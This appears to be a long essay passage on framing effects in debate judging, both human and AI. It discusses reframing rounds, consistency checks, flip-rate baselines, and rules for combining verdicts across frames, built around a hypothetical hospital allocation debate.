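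That last finding suggests a possible advantage of Rapoport's rule. A judge who leans toward the City plan would read the case for equal chances in the words of the City debater, an ally on this question, and might resist it less. This is speculative, though, and changing the judge's attitude isn't the goal, because a judge who switches plans may depend on the frame as much as before.

### Philosophers who knew about framing

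An experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, suggests that thinking about other descriptions is not enough to remove a framing effect, even for professional philosophers. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone answered two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the outcomes as people saved and the other as people who would die.

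Half of the participants were in a reflection condition. Their instructions asked them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, variants of the scenario, and "different ways of describing the case". They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The instructions slowed them down, raising the median time on the first of the two problems from 45 to 77 seconds.

On that first problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Reflection did not detectably shrink the effect in either group, and neither did familiarity with framing effects, which 62% of the philosophers reported.

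The order of moral dilemmas also affected philosophy professors who specialized in ethics. Participants rated how bad it is to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it toward one person, and how bad it is to do so by dropping or pushing someone into its path. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated both acts the same when the diversion came first, and 56% did when it came second.

The researchers chose famous problems to give experts the best chance of noticing the framing. A reframing round that only told the judge to imagine the other side's description would probably work no better.

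### Imagining a frame and reading one

The same experiment also tested the effect of actually showing people the opposite wording, because everyone saw it in their second problem. In both groups, choices on that problem were closer to an even split. The odds of choosing the risky program fell by about two-thirds when the "die" wording came second and slightly more than doubled when the "saved" wording did, according to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's regression estimates. We can apply these changes to the share of philosophers who chose the risky program in their first problem. That share would fall from 79% to about 57% with the "die" wording and rise from 32% to about 51% with the "saved" wording, narrowing the gap from 47 points to about six.

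The narrow gap may be mostly carry-over from the first problem, so it doesn't establish that the wording had stopped influencing the philosophers. Suppose half of them simply repeated their first choice and the other half judged the second problem afresh. The repeated answers would still reflect the first wording, and both figures would come out at about 56%. In a reframing round, the judge reads both frames before giving any verdict and so has no earlier answer to repeat. The experiment can't show how large the gap would be in that case.

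There is still good reason to expect a written frame to help more than an imagined one. An instruction to imagine other descriptions is easy to follow badly. The philosophers could have spent their extra half minute on the arguments for their first choice, or on a trivial rewording, and no one would have known. With a written frame, the organizers can at least check that the judge was shown the other description.

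An advocate also knows what to include in the case for their side. A judge who thinks in terms of total lives might imagine the Even plan's case as "some people care about fairness", which is easy to dismiss. The Even debater would mention the country patient with a 10% chance. Under Rapoport's rule, the City debater writes the restatement, but it has to satisfy the Even debater, who knows that this patient belongs in it.

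But an advocate's frame is meant to persuade, and two opposing slants cancel only if they are equally strong. The judge has also already read the opponent's frame in the opponent's opening speech, so the restatement has to add something, perhaps by correcting a caricature or by showing that both sides accept the opponent's consideration as relevant.

### AI systems that rewrite the question

An AI judge can produce the opposite wording itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses this idea to reduce social bias in language models. The model first answers a question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. For example, a claim that men are more rational than women might become one that women are more emotional than men. The model then uses both wordings to draft a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, and revises its answer.

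They measured the effect of wording as a framing disparity, the difference between a model's bias on positively worded questions, P⁺, and on negatively worded ones, P⁻:

FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻).

BBQ, one of the benchmarks used to test DeFrame, describes two people from different social groups and leaves out the information needed to answer a question about them. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is above zero when a model relies on the stereotype and below zero when it leans the other way. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Across eight models, DeFrame reduced the size of the disparity on BBQ by 92% on average and the bias by 93%.

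Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, which shows how much the rewriting contributed. These are the absolute values of the disparity for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Steps | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Write a guideline, then revise | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the question, write a guideline, then revise | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

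Rewriting the question almost eliminated the remaining disparity for disability but made little difference for gender and race, where most of the improvement came from the other steps. The full procedure was still the most reliable across the benchmarks, but it used four model calls per question instead of one.

DeFrame did better than the philosophers' 15-second pause, possibly because the model had to write the alternative down and use it. It also had an easier task, because a model can become both fair and consistent on BBQ by answering "unknown" under both wordings. The hospital debate has no such answer, so an AI judge that applied the same procedure might become perfectly consistent by always choosing the City plan, and nobody could check whether it had weighed equality properly or just stopped considering it. DeFrame's main experiments also used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters,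 and no opponent checked the rewritten question.

### Debates without rebuttals

Adding a round to a debate is worthwhile only if judges use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate beat a format in which only the proposer spoke by 14 to 16 percentage points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no gain.

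They then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the opening statements. In the three pairings where debate had helped, nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism, since the scores without rebuttals were statistically indistinguishable from those with them and the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases.

An example from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post, suggests why. A program had to decide whether it could build a certain kind of tree from *n* nodes with a given sum *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Working alone, the judge checked details within the proposer's framing by retracing the supplied examples, and it approved the program. The critic's opening gave the judge a different framing by pointing out the true minimum. The judge then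 tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and changed its verdict.

This evidence applies only partly to reframing rounds. The rebuttals that Elasky and colleagues removed were further advocacy, and none had to restate the opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction. Their problems also had known answers, so one good counterexample could settle the matter, whereas no counterexample could show that the City plan is wrong. The experiment also measured verdicts from existing models and did not train debaters, who might learn to argue more honestly if they knew a restatement was coming.

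It does suggest keeping the round short and putting it early, and it also suggests how the round could fail. In the two pairings without a gain, judges often summarized the criticism without checking it. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A judge that doesn't check might take the City debater's fair account of equal chances as an admission that the Even plan is better.

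A direct test would hold the hospital debate under both questions, total lives and equal chances, in three formats: opening speeches only, opening speeches plus a reframing round, and opening speeches plus an ordinary round of the same length. If the gap between results under the two questions narrowed with the reframing round but not with the ordinary one, the restating would explain the change.

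## What does it mean when a verdict flips, and what should follow?

Counterbalancing and reframing rounds are meant to reduce the influence of order and wording. A consistency check is meant to detect the flips that remain. For example, a judge in the hospital case might pick the City plan when asked about total lives and the Even plan when asked about equal chances.

A flip is easier to detect than to act on. Some judges would change their verdict even if they read the identical question twice, so the framing may not have caused the flip. A flip also doesn't show which of the two verdicts to keep.

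### Measuring one trade-off twice

Consistency checks come from decision analysis, a set of methods for making complicated choices, partly by putting numbers on what people care about. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) describes how someone with conflicting aims can examine their preferences step by step, for example by measuring the same trade-off with two methods.

An analyst might ask a judge how many patients a plan that gives patients equal chances would have to save to be just as good as the City plan, which saves 100. The judge answers 94, which implies that the judge values equal chances at six lives. Later the analyst asks the judge to choose between the City plan and the Even plan, which saves 90, and the judge picks the Even plan. The answers conflict because the Even plan saves four fewer patients than the 94 the judge required. The analyst then shows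 the judge both answers and asks the judge to reconcile them. The judge might lower the 94 to 88, switch to the City plan, or notice a consideration that was hard to see in one of the questions. The Las Vegas players in the study Slovic describes would have failed a check like this, since they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports a larger check on twenty US Air Force pilots. For each pilot, researchers built a formula that scored the safety of a landing from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. The pilots then picked the better situation in each of forty pairs. The researchers compared these picks with the ones the formulas implied and judged the match satisfactory.

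Showing people that they have made an error works better for some errors than for others. Few people insist that two events together are more likely than one of them alone once they see the logic. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses among the biases that tend to resist logic and training. They suggest measuring preferences for gains and losses separately, and recommend cross-checking with a second method for several other biases.

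A judge who admits the conflict still has to decide which answer to change. *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments* (1978) points out that decision analysis requires a person's judgments to be coherent but does not specify how to reconcile those that aren't. Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, tried to prevent conflicts by training people first. Two managers of oyster habitats practiced on unrelated tasks and then on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Their answers seemed free of the well-known bias of giving the most important attribute too much weight, though two people are not much evidence.

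### The same judge or different judges

A debate organizer could copy the procedure fairly directly by having the judge read the speeches under the question about total lives and give a verdict, then read the same speeches under the question about equal chances and give another. The speeches have to stay the same because new arguments could themselves cause a flip. If the verdicts differ, the organizer shows the judge both verdicts and the judge's reasons for them, then asks for one verdict that explains how much weight each consideration deserves.

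With human judges, carry-over can hide flips. If half of the judges remember their first verdict and repeat it, a true flip rate of 30% will appear as 15%. Making a decision can also change the preferences the organizer wants to check. Simon and colleagues describe studies in which participants rated features of jobs, such as the salary and the commute, and later chose between two offers with some of those features. When participants rated the features again around the time of the choice, their ratings had shifted to support their choice more strongly.

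Giving each frame to different judges avoids this contamination, but then the organizer learns only how the groups differ. After balancing for speaking order, 35% of the hospital judges chose the Even plan under the question about total lives and 65% under the question about equal chances. To see how many individuals would have flipped, let *x* be the percentage who would choose the Even plan under both questions. Then 35 − *x* would choose it only under total lives, and 65 − *x* only under equal chances. The rest would choose the City plan both times, and they make up

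100 − x − (35 − x) − (65 − x) = x.

The judges who flip are those who choose the Even plan under only one question, so the flip rate is

(35 − x) + (65 − x) = 100 − 2x.

No group can be smaller than zero, so *x* lies between 0 and 35, and the flip rate lies between 30% and 100%.

| Judges who would choose | Fewest flips (x = 35) | Most flips (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Even plan both times | 35% | 0% |
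| City plan both times | 35% | 0% |
| City under total lives, Even under equal chances | 30% | 65% |
| Even under total lives, City under equal chances | 0% | 35% |
| All who flip | 30% | 100% |

The upper extreme is hard to believe because it requires 35% of the judges to favor the Even plan when the question stresses total lives and abandon it when the question stresses equal chances. If nobody moves against the frame like this, the flip rate is exactly 30%, but we can't confirm that with data from separate groups. For the same reason, a gap of zero doesn't show that verdicts are stable. If support were 50% under both questions, anywhere from none to all of the judges might have flipped.

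With an AI judge, the organizers can count individual flips directly by putting each question to it in a fresh session.

### A baseline for the flip rate

A judge who finds the hospital plans nearly equal may choose differently on two readings of the same question. If the judge picks the Even plan with probability *p* each time, two independent verdicts will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 45.5% when *p* is 35%, and a maximum of 50% when *p* is 50%. Organizers can therefore learn little from a flip rate until they have also measured how often verdicts change when the same question is repeated unchanged.

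Suppose 42% of judges flip between the two questions, and 18% give different verdicts when they get the identical question twice. Subtracting one figure from the other suggests that the frame moved 24% of them. This is too low, because noise hides flips as well as creating them. A judge whom the frame would move may slip on one of the two verdicts and seem consistent. If *f* is the share the frame really moves and *r* is the disagreement on the identical question, the observed flip rate is

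f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r,

which gives

f = (0.42 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 37.5%.

This assumes that slips are independent and equally common among all judges and under both questions. Hard cases probably produce more of them.

In the same example, about 27% of the judges who flip do so only by chance, and 18% of those whom the frame does move pass the check. One flip by one judge is therefore weak evidence of framing. Organizers can get stronger evidence by asking an AI judge each question many times and comparing the majority verdicts. With people, they would need more judges instead, because someone who is asked repeatedly can remember their earlier answers.

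Carro and colleagues measured a baseline of this kind for the four models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They gave each model each scenario six times in identical words and found almost no variation. GPT-4o never gave more than one answer in six that differed from the rest, and its average works out to one such answer in four of the 145 scenarios. But that average applies only to the 145 scenarios that had passed a consistency filter, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers varied on the 155 that failed.

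### How often AI models change position

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task close to a judge's, choosing between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal roles. The researchers then rewrote each case to push the model toward the option it had rejected. One kind of frame emphasized the values behind that option. Another described it in terms of the short run and the model's original choice in terms of the long run, and a third described the rejected option more vividly. As a baseline, the models also saw paraphrases that changed the wording without adding a frame.

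The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the paraphrase baseline in brackets.

| Frame | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Emphasizing other values flipped about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing did. Vivid descriptions flipped no more than paraphrasing, but without that baseline, Llama's 17.4% flip rate would have looked like a real effect. Greater size did not prevent flips. Llama-3.1-70B flipped in 86.1% of cases on average, more than noise alone could explain, because random answers disagree at most half the time.

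These rates may be higher than an organizer would see with ordinary rewording, because every frame pushed against the model's first choice. A skilled debate opponent would do the same. Some of the rewrites also arguably change facts that were supposed to stay fixed. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" could become "a contested idea raising an open debate", which removes the statement that the ideology is harmful.

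*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used a looser measure of consistency. It has about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies on Wikipedia. For example, a model might be prompted to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall and, separately, why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another AI model rated how well the two responses agreed, from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for complete agreement. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, Claude Opus 4.1 66.1, GPT-5 26.4 and o4-mini 12.0. Pairs of responses written to contradict each other scored 8.1, so o4-mini came close to arguing whichever side it was prompted to argue.

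Refusals account for part of the difference. A model that refused both prompts scored 100 for that pair, and one that refused a single prompt scored 50. About 30 of Haiku 3.5's 69 points came from refusals, compared with fewer than 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 68.3. A low score is better evidence that a model readily accepts a question's premise than that its verdicts flip, because the prompts told the models to explain a belief rather than choose between two. That habit would be worrying in a judge, but a debater has to write a good case for each side.

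With factual questions, a flip at least proves that one of the answers was wrong. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about legal, financial and medical cases with known answers, varying whether the question named the right answer or a wrong one. On yes/no questions the models averaged 52 to 61% correct, but no model had even one case where it got every version right. On multiple-choice questions they averaged 48 to 60% and got every version right in 1 to 35% of cases.

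The zero is less damning than it sounds, because each yes/no case had about 63 versions. A model that judged each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases. An organizer who checks more frames will therefore flag more verdicts, even with the same judge.

All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so organizers would need to measure the rate for their own judge.

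### Judges who pass for the wrong reason

A judge who ignores country patients will choose the City plan under every question and pass every check. A judge who skips the speeches and picks the plan that comes first alphabetically will do the same. Gupta and colleagues concede that a model can score well on their benchmark while holding values that many people find undesirable.

The judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may be a real example. It tended to favor the same answer to a scenario whoever argued for it, with agreement of 84.5% across the simultaneous debates and 85.9% across the sequential ones. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. But many of the scenarios had an obvious answer, which a fair judge would also have picked repeatedly.

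Organizers could measure how much bias gets past the checks by planting a biased belief in some judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, some AI judges received a prior belief and were told to take it into account, but they could revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge in the hospital debate with the planted belief that only total lives matter would pass a consistency check across frames, however badly it treated the case for equality.

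Changing a fact that ought to matter would identify some of these judges. If the Even plan saved 60 patients in each place, it would beat the City plan on total lives as well as on equal chances. A judge who still chose the City plan could not be weighing either consideration. The alphabetical judge would fail this test, but the judge who counts only lives would correctly switch and pass, so consistency can't show that a set of values is good.

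### What to do with a flagged verdict

Suppose the judge's verdict in the hospital debate flips often enough that noise is an unlikely explanation. The organizers could decline to issue a verdict. This does little harm in an experiment, but a health service that gets no verdict keeps its current arrangement, which may favor the city or the countryside just as strongly as either plan. If a large share of verdicts flip, abstaining also leaves many questions undecided.

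Escalating the case to a senior judge or a panel makes sense if they have more time, more relevant knowledge, or the authority to make a contested choice for the public. Expertise alone is a poor reason, given how strongly framing affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. The new judge or panel should see both questions and both original verdicts. Otherwise they may repeat whichever verdict goes with the question they receive.

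Asking the original judge to reconcile the verdicts usually takes less work, and it produces a reason that others can examine. However, the judge may invent that reason to defend the first verdict. The order in which the judge sees the two verdicts could also matter, so the organizers should vary it. AI judges need to be shown the conflict, not just given a general instruction to be objective. When Hwang and colleagues tried such an instruction, flip rates rose from 28.6% to 50.7% for Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% for Qwen. Their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activations as well as its instructions, lowered the rates to between 13 and 21%. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and a judge that flips less often could still be consistently biased.

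The organizers could instead report the split, with 35% support for the Even plan under one question and 65% under the other. A health minister would then see that the disagreement is about which standard to apply, and could take responsibility for choosing one. The report is less useful to someone training a debater, who needs to know which side to reward.

The best response depends on what caused the flip. If only the speaking order changed, there is no reason to prefer either verdict, so averaging over both orders makes more sense than asking the judge to defend one. If the wording changed from "100 of 200 patients live" to "100 of 200 patients die", most judges would accept that the two descriptions mean the same, so asking them to reconcile their verdicts has a good chance of producing one they can stand by. If the focus changed from total lives to equal chances, the flip may reflect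 a real conflict between two things the judge values. Reporting the flip preserves that information, which pressing for a single answer may hide.

### What filtering removes

Researchers often simply discard the cases that fail. Carro and colleagues started with 300 subjective scenarios. They asked each of four models about each scenario five times, recorded the model's most common answer, and then reworded the scenario. If any model's answer changed, they dropped the scenario for all four. This left 145 scenarios, so the filter removed 52% of them before the debates began.

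The number of scenarios lost depends partly on the rule that a failure by any one model removed the scenario. A failure rate of about 17% for each model would have removed that many if the models had failed independently, whereas each would have needed a rate of 52% if they had all failed on the same scenarios. The filter still suited its purpose, which was to find scenarios on which every model had a stable belief to compare with the position it later argued.

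But such a filter is more likely to keep easy scenarios, because a model is less likely to waver over them. Carro and colleagues' examples include whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. Some hard cases survived too, such as the teacher and the cheating student. Kim and colleagues found similar clustering in factual questions. Phi-4 answered every multiple-choice version of a case correctly in more than a third of cases. That would almost never have happened if its errors had been independent, so they must have been concentrated in the other cases.

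This matters if developers use the remaining verdicts to train debaters or judges. If 10% of verdicts flip on 500 easy questions and 60% flip on 500 hard ones, discarding the flips leaves 450 easy questions and 200 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 31%. The remaining hard verdicts will also come disproportionately from judges with a fixed view, including judges biased the same way in every frame. A debater trained on this set would get less practice with conflicts like the one between the hospital plans, and would learn about them from the judges least open to argument.

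Developers can limit the damage from filtering by recording how many debates of each kind they remove from training, and by keeping the flagged debates as a separate test set. A debater that improves on the remaining questions but not on the flagged ones has learned mainly to handle cases where the framing made little difference.

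## How should verdicts from different frames be combined?

For a single decision, it may be enough to report 35% support for the Even plan under one question and 65% under the other. Organizers who have to settle hundreds of such cases, or who need one result per debate, want a rule for combining the verdicts.

The simplest rule is to average the support over the frames. Another is to count each frame as one vote for the plan that most of its judges chose. A stricter rule declares a winner only if the same plan wins in every frame. A fourth rule counts only the judges who don't flip. The table applies these rules to the hospital figures and to an invented case with three frames. Its last row assumes that every flip follows the frame, an assumption examined below.

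| Rule | Support for Even: 35%, 65% | Support for Even: 40%, 40%, 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Average support | 50%, a tie | 48%, City plan wins |
| One vote per frame | 1 to 1, a tie | 2 to 1, City plan wins |
| Same winner in every frame | No verdict | No verdict |
| Only judges who never flip | 35 to 35, a tie | 40 to 35, Even plan wins |

The hospital figures are symmetrical, so no rule that treats all plans equally and all frames equally can produce a winner. In the other case, the rules give different results, so an organizer who chooses the rule after seeing the figures can also choose which plan wins.

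### Winning in every frame

Economists usually judge whether a change makes someone better off by asking what that person would choose. This method gives conflicting answers if the choice depends on something like the order of the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious replacement, written *xP\*y*. It ranks option *x* above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when both are available, under any of the conditions that count. This rule ranks the City plan above the Even plan for a judge who picks the City plan under both hospital questions, and leaves the plans unranked for a judge whose choice changes between the questions.

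This rule never overrules a choice. If a judge picks the Even plan in at least one admissible frame, the rule does not rank the City plan above it for that judge. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

The ranking also cannot run in a circle if the organizers ask about all the plans at once. Suppose a judge comparing two plans at a time picks City over Even, Even over a third plan, and the third plan over City, but picks City when shown all three together. The rule puts City above Even and Even above the third plan. It leaves City and the third plan unranked, because the judge has chosen each when the other was available, so City is the only plan with nothing ranked above it. If the organizers hold only two-sided debates, which is the normal format, the ranking does run in a circle.

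However, the rule gives no answer when choices conflict. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often this happens, using 102 students' choices among payment plans and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Choices formed cycles for 53% of the students and for every household. Even so, the rule left these inconsistent choosers with an average of only 1.32 options per menu for the students and 1.31 for the households. An average of one would mean a definite recommendation every time.

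That is less precise than it sounds, because a debate has only two options. The rule leaves either one plan or both, so the average number left is one plus the share of judges who flip. An average of 1.3 would mean that 30% of judges flip and leave the plans unranked, which is the lowest rate the hospital figures allow. Debaters also use frames to pull judges in opposite directions, while nobody arranged the groceries to do that to shoppers. According to an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the rule gives tight predictions for most of the choice patterns people actually showed, but no clear guidance for most hypothetical ones. Judges' choices in a value debate may well be closer to the hypothetical patterns.

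### Counting the judges who do not flip

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, infer more by making stronger assumptions. Their method estimates what consistent choosers prefer even if each person has seen only one frame. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data under an opt-in rule, and 65% do under an opt-out rule.

The method assumes that the frame does not change which option a person really prefers, and that people are assigned to frames at random. It also assumes that people who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option. The judge in the last section who always picks the plan that comes first alphabetically would violate this assumption. The last assumption, frame monotonicity, is that anyone whose choice changes with the frame chooses the option the frame favors.

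With these assumptions, the hospital figures reveal a good deal. The 35% who choose the Even plan under the total-lives question have gone against the frame, so they would choose it under the other question too. Under the equal-chances question, 35% choose the City plan against the frame, and they would also choose it both times. That accounts for 70% of the judges, split evenly between the plans. The remaining 30% are flippers. In general, if *Y*₀ is the support for the Even plan in the frame less favorable to it and *Y*₁ the support in the more favorable one, its share among the non-flippers is

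Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

For the hospital this is 0.35/0.70, or 50%. For the company's customers it is 0.40/0.75, so about 53% of those unaffected by the default would share their data.

With two frames, this rule always picks the same winner as the average, because *Y*₀ exceeds 1 − *Y*₁ exactly when average support exceeds 50%. But the margins differ. If each frame appears equally often, half of the flippers end up on each side, which pulls the average toward 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that this can change the result of a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose 40% of judges choose the Even plan in one frame and 75% in the other, and the health service requires 60% support. Average support is 57.5%, so the plan fails. Support among the non-flippers is 40/65, or 61.5%, so under this rule the plan passes.

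Monotonicity may not hold. A judge who notices that the question favors equality might resent the push and choose the City plan. The formula treats such judges as consistent and counts half of them for each side, so its estimate also moves toward 50%. Without the assumption, the true share among the company's consistent customers could be anywhere from 53% to 100%. The hospital's non-flippers would still split evenly, but they could make up anywhere from 0% to 70% of the judges, as the earlier bounds on the flip rate imply. The figures would then place no limit on what the judges as a whole prefer.

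Judges who move against the frame can make even a win in both frames misleading. Suppose the Even plan wins 55% in one frame and 60% in the other. Up to 40% of the judges could be choosing it only in the first frame and 45% only in the second, leaving 15% who choose it both times. The other 85% would be flippers, who might all really prefer the City plan. Such a group is hard to imagine, but the two percentages don't rule it out.

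With more than two options, the share of a group choosing each one can sometimes show that an assumption about how frames work is false. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, ask whether a frame such as a "best-seller" label simply makes a product more attractive to each buyer. In their example, 70% of buyers choose product *a* when no product has a label, 45% when only *b* or only *c* has one, and 10% when both do. Each label alone draws away 25% of buyers, so if that were all labels did, the two together could draw away at most 50%, and at least 20% would stay with *a*, rather than the 10% in the example. Organizers with three plans to compare could run the same test by emphasizing the consideration that most favors one plan, then the one that most favors another, then both.

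### What the flippers want

Even if monotonicity holds, the method gives no information about the flippers' preferences. They chose the City plan when the question favored it and the Even plan when the question favored that, which is what flippers of any persuasion would do. If *q* is the share of flippers who really prefer the Even plan, its true support among all the hospital judges is

0.35 + 0.30q.

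This is 35% if every flipper prefers the City plan and 65% if every flipper prefers the Even plan. The method narrows the answer to the range between the two original verdicts, and narrowing it further requires another assumption.

One option is to deny that flippers have a preference that counts. Goldin and Reck mention this position, and it fits the idea that preferences are constructed, in which case there may be no *q* to find. But excluding flippers means ignoring 30% of the judges, possibly those who take both lives and equality seriously.

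Another is to assume that flippers want the same things as everyone else, so that *q* is also 50%. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many settings. In their data on workplace pensions, employees whose enrollment depended on the default differed systematically from the rest and had a stronger preference for being in the plan. Something similar could happen with the hospital if judges who care about equality hold firm views, while judges who favor the City plan do so weakly and flip more often.

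Goldin and Reck's first remedy is to compare flippers with non-flippers of the same kind. Suppose half the hospital judges live in the city and half in the countryside.

| Judges | Even plan, total lives | Even plan, equal chances | Non-flippers | Even plan's share of non-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20% | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| Country | 50% | 70% | 80% | 63% |
| All | 35% | 65% | 70% | 50% |

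City judges flip more often, so they are underrepresented among the non-flippers. Restoring the two groups to equal weight lowers support for the Even plan from 50% to about 48%, and the City plan wins. This assumes that flippers and non-flippers within each group have the same preferences, which is more believable than the blanket assumption but still unproven.

Their other remedy is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. The organizers could give some judges an extra hour. If 37% of those judges supported the Even plan under the total-lives frame and 55% did under the equal-chances frame, 37% would now choose it consistently and 45% would consistently choose the City plan. The share of judges who flip would have fallen by twelve points, with two going to the Even plan and ten to the City plan, which suggests that the flippers lean toward the City plan.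 But if judges construct their preferences as they read, the extra hour may have created that leaning.

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, are skeptical of such inferences in general. They argue that choosing the best policy for people who make mistakes requires knowing what those people want and how their choices depart from it, and that planners rarely have this knowledge. Their analysis assumes that people have stable preferences underneath the mistakes, and a debate organizer can't count on even that. It seems wiser to publish the range from 35% to 65% alongside any single estimate.

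### How the list of frames affects the result

So far the two questions have been a given. Suppose someone adds a third, "Which plan treats city and country patients alike?", which is close to a copy of the equal-chances question and also draws 65% support for the Even plan. Average support rises from 50% to

(35 + 65 + 65) / 3 = 55%,

and the Even plan wins. It also wins by two frames to one if each frame counts as a vote. No judge has changed their mind about anything, and the debate contains no new consideration.

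Adding a copy of a frame doesn't change the result under the stricter rules. If judges answer the new question as they answered the old one, still no plan wins every frame, and the non-flippers still split 35 to 35. But one extreme frame can change the result under either rule. Suppose the organizers ask, "Could you tell a country patient that they have a 10% chance because of their address?", and 90% of judges choose the Even plan. Only 10% would now choose the City plan in every frame, against 35% for the Even plan, so the Even plan wins 78% of the non-flippers. Under the rule that a plan must win every frame, the same question could block a City plan that had won all the others comfortably.

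Organizers can deal with copies by grouping similar questions and averaging within each group before averaging across groups. The two questions about equality then count as one, and the hospital result returns to 50%. To decide whether to group two questions, organizers could show both to the same judges and count how often the verdicts change. If the verdicts change no more often than when judges see one question twice, the questions can be treated as copies. The test would miss some distinctions, since two different considerations can favor the same plan.

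When some frames are extreme, someone has to decide which frames count. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made in conditions that confuse or manipulate people, but want the reasons stated openly and, where possible, based on objective criteria. Their example of the difficulty is a person who chooses one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the early choice because it was made more calmly, others the later one because the reward was real by then, and the choices alone don't show which view is right. Excluding frames can only add to the rankings their rule produces, so someone with the power to exclude frames can usually obtain a verdict. Including frames can only remove rankings, so someone with the power to include them can usually prevent a verdict.

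### Who may choose the frames

A health service could publish a fixed list of questions before it knows which plans it will compare. Nobody could then tailor the questions to a favored plan, and different decisions would be comparable. But whoever writes the list settles a great deal in advance. If the list contains only questions about total lives, plans like the Even plan will start at a disadvantage every time, and any consideration the writers forgot will be left out until someone revises the list.

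Nomination is more flexible. Each debater proposes one frame and both count equally, so neither side can crowd the list with copies. In the hospital debate, this would probably produce the two original questions. But one debater's frame may still be more persuasive than the other's. If the Even debater found a question that drew 75% support instead of 65%, average support for the Even plan would be 55%, and it would win because of better wording.

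The organizers could instead ask a large group of people, such as the patients the plans affect, how they would put the question, and draw frames from the answers at random. Copies are less of a problem here, because if two-thirds of those people see the decision as one about equality, there is a case for giving equality two-thirds of the weight, and the 55% might be the right figure. But the result depends on whom the organizers ask, and small samples vary a lot. Suppose half of the collected questions give the same result as the total-lives question and half the same as the equal-chances one. The average over *n* random frames then has a standard deviation of 15/√n points, which is almost nine points for three frames and three points for 25. With three frames, one plan would always win, but which one would depend on chance.

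For a public body, a fixed list with one nomination from each side seems the most defensible of these. It limits tailoring and lets debaters supply a missing consideration. The organizers should also choose the aggregation rule in advance, because different rules often give different verdicts.

### More judges with the same bias

When a result is close, asking more judges reduces chance error but doesn't remove bias from the framing. The standard error of a 50% result is about five points with 100 independent judges and half a point with 10,000. If the question's wording raises support by 15 points, the larger group gives a more precise estimate that is still about 15 points too high.

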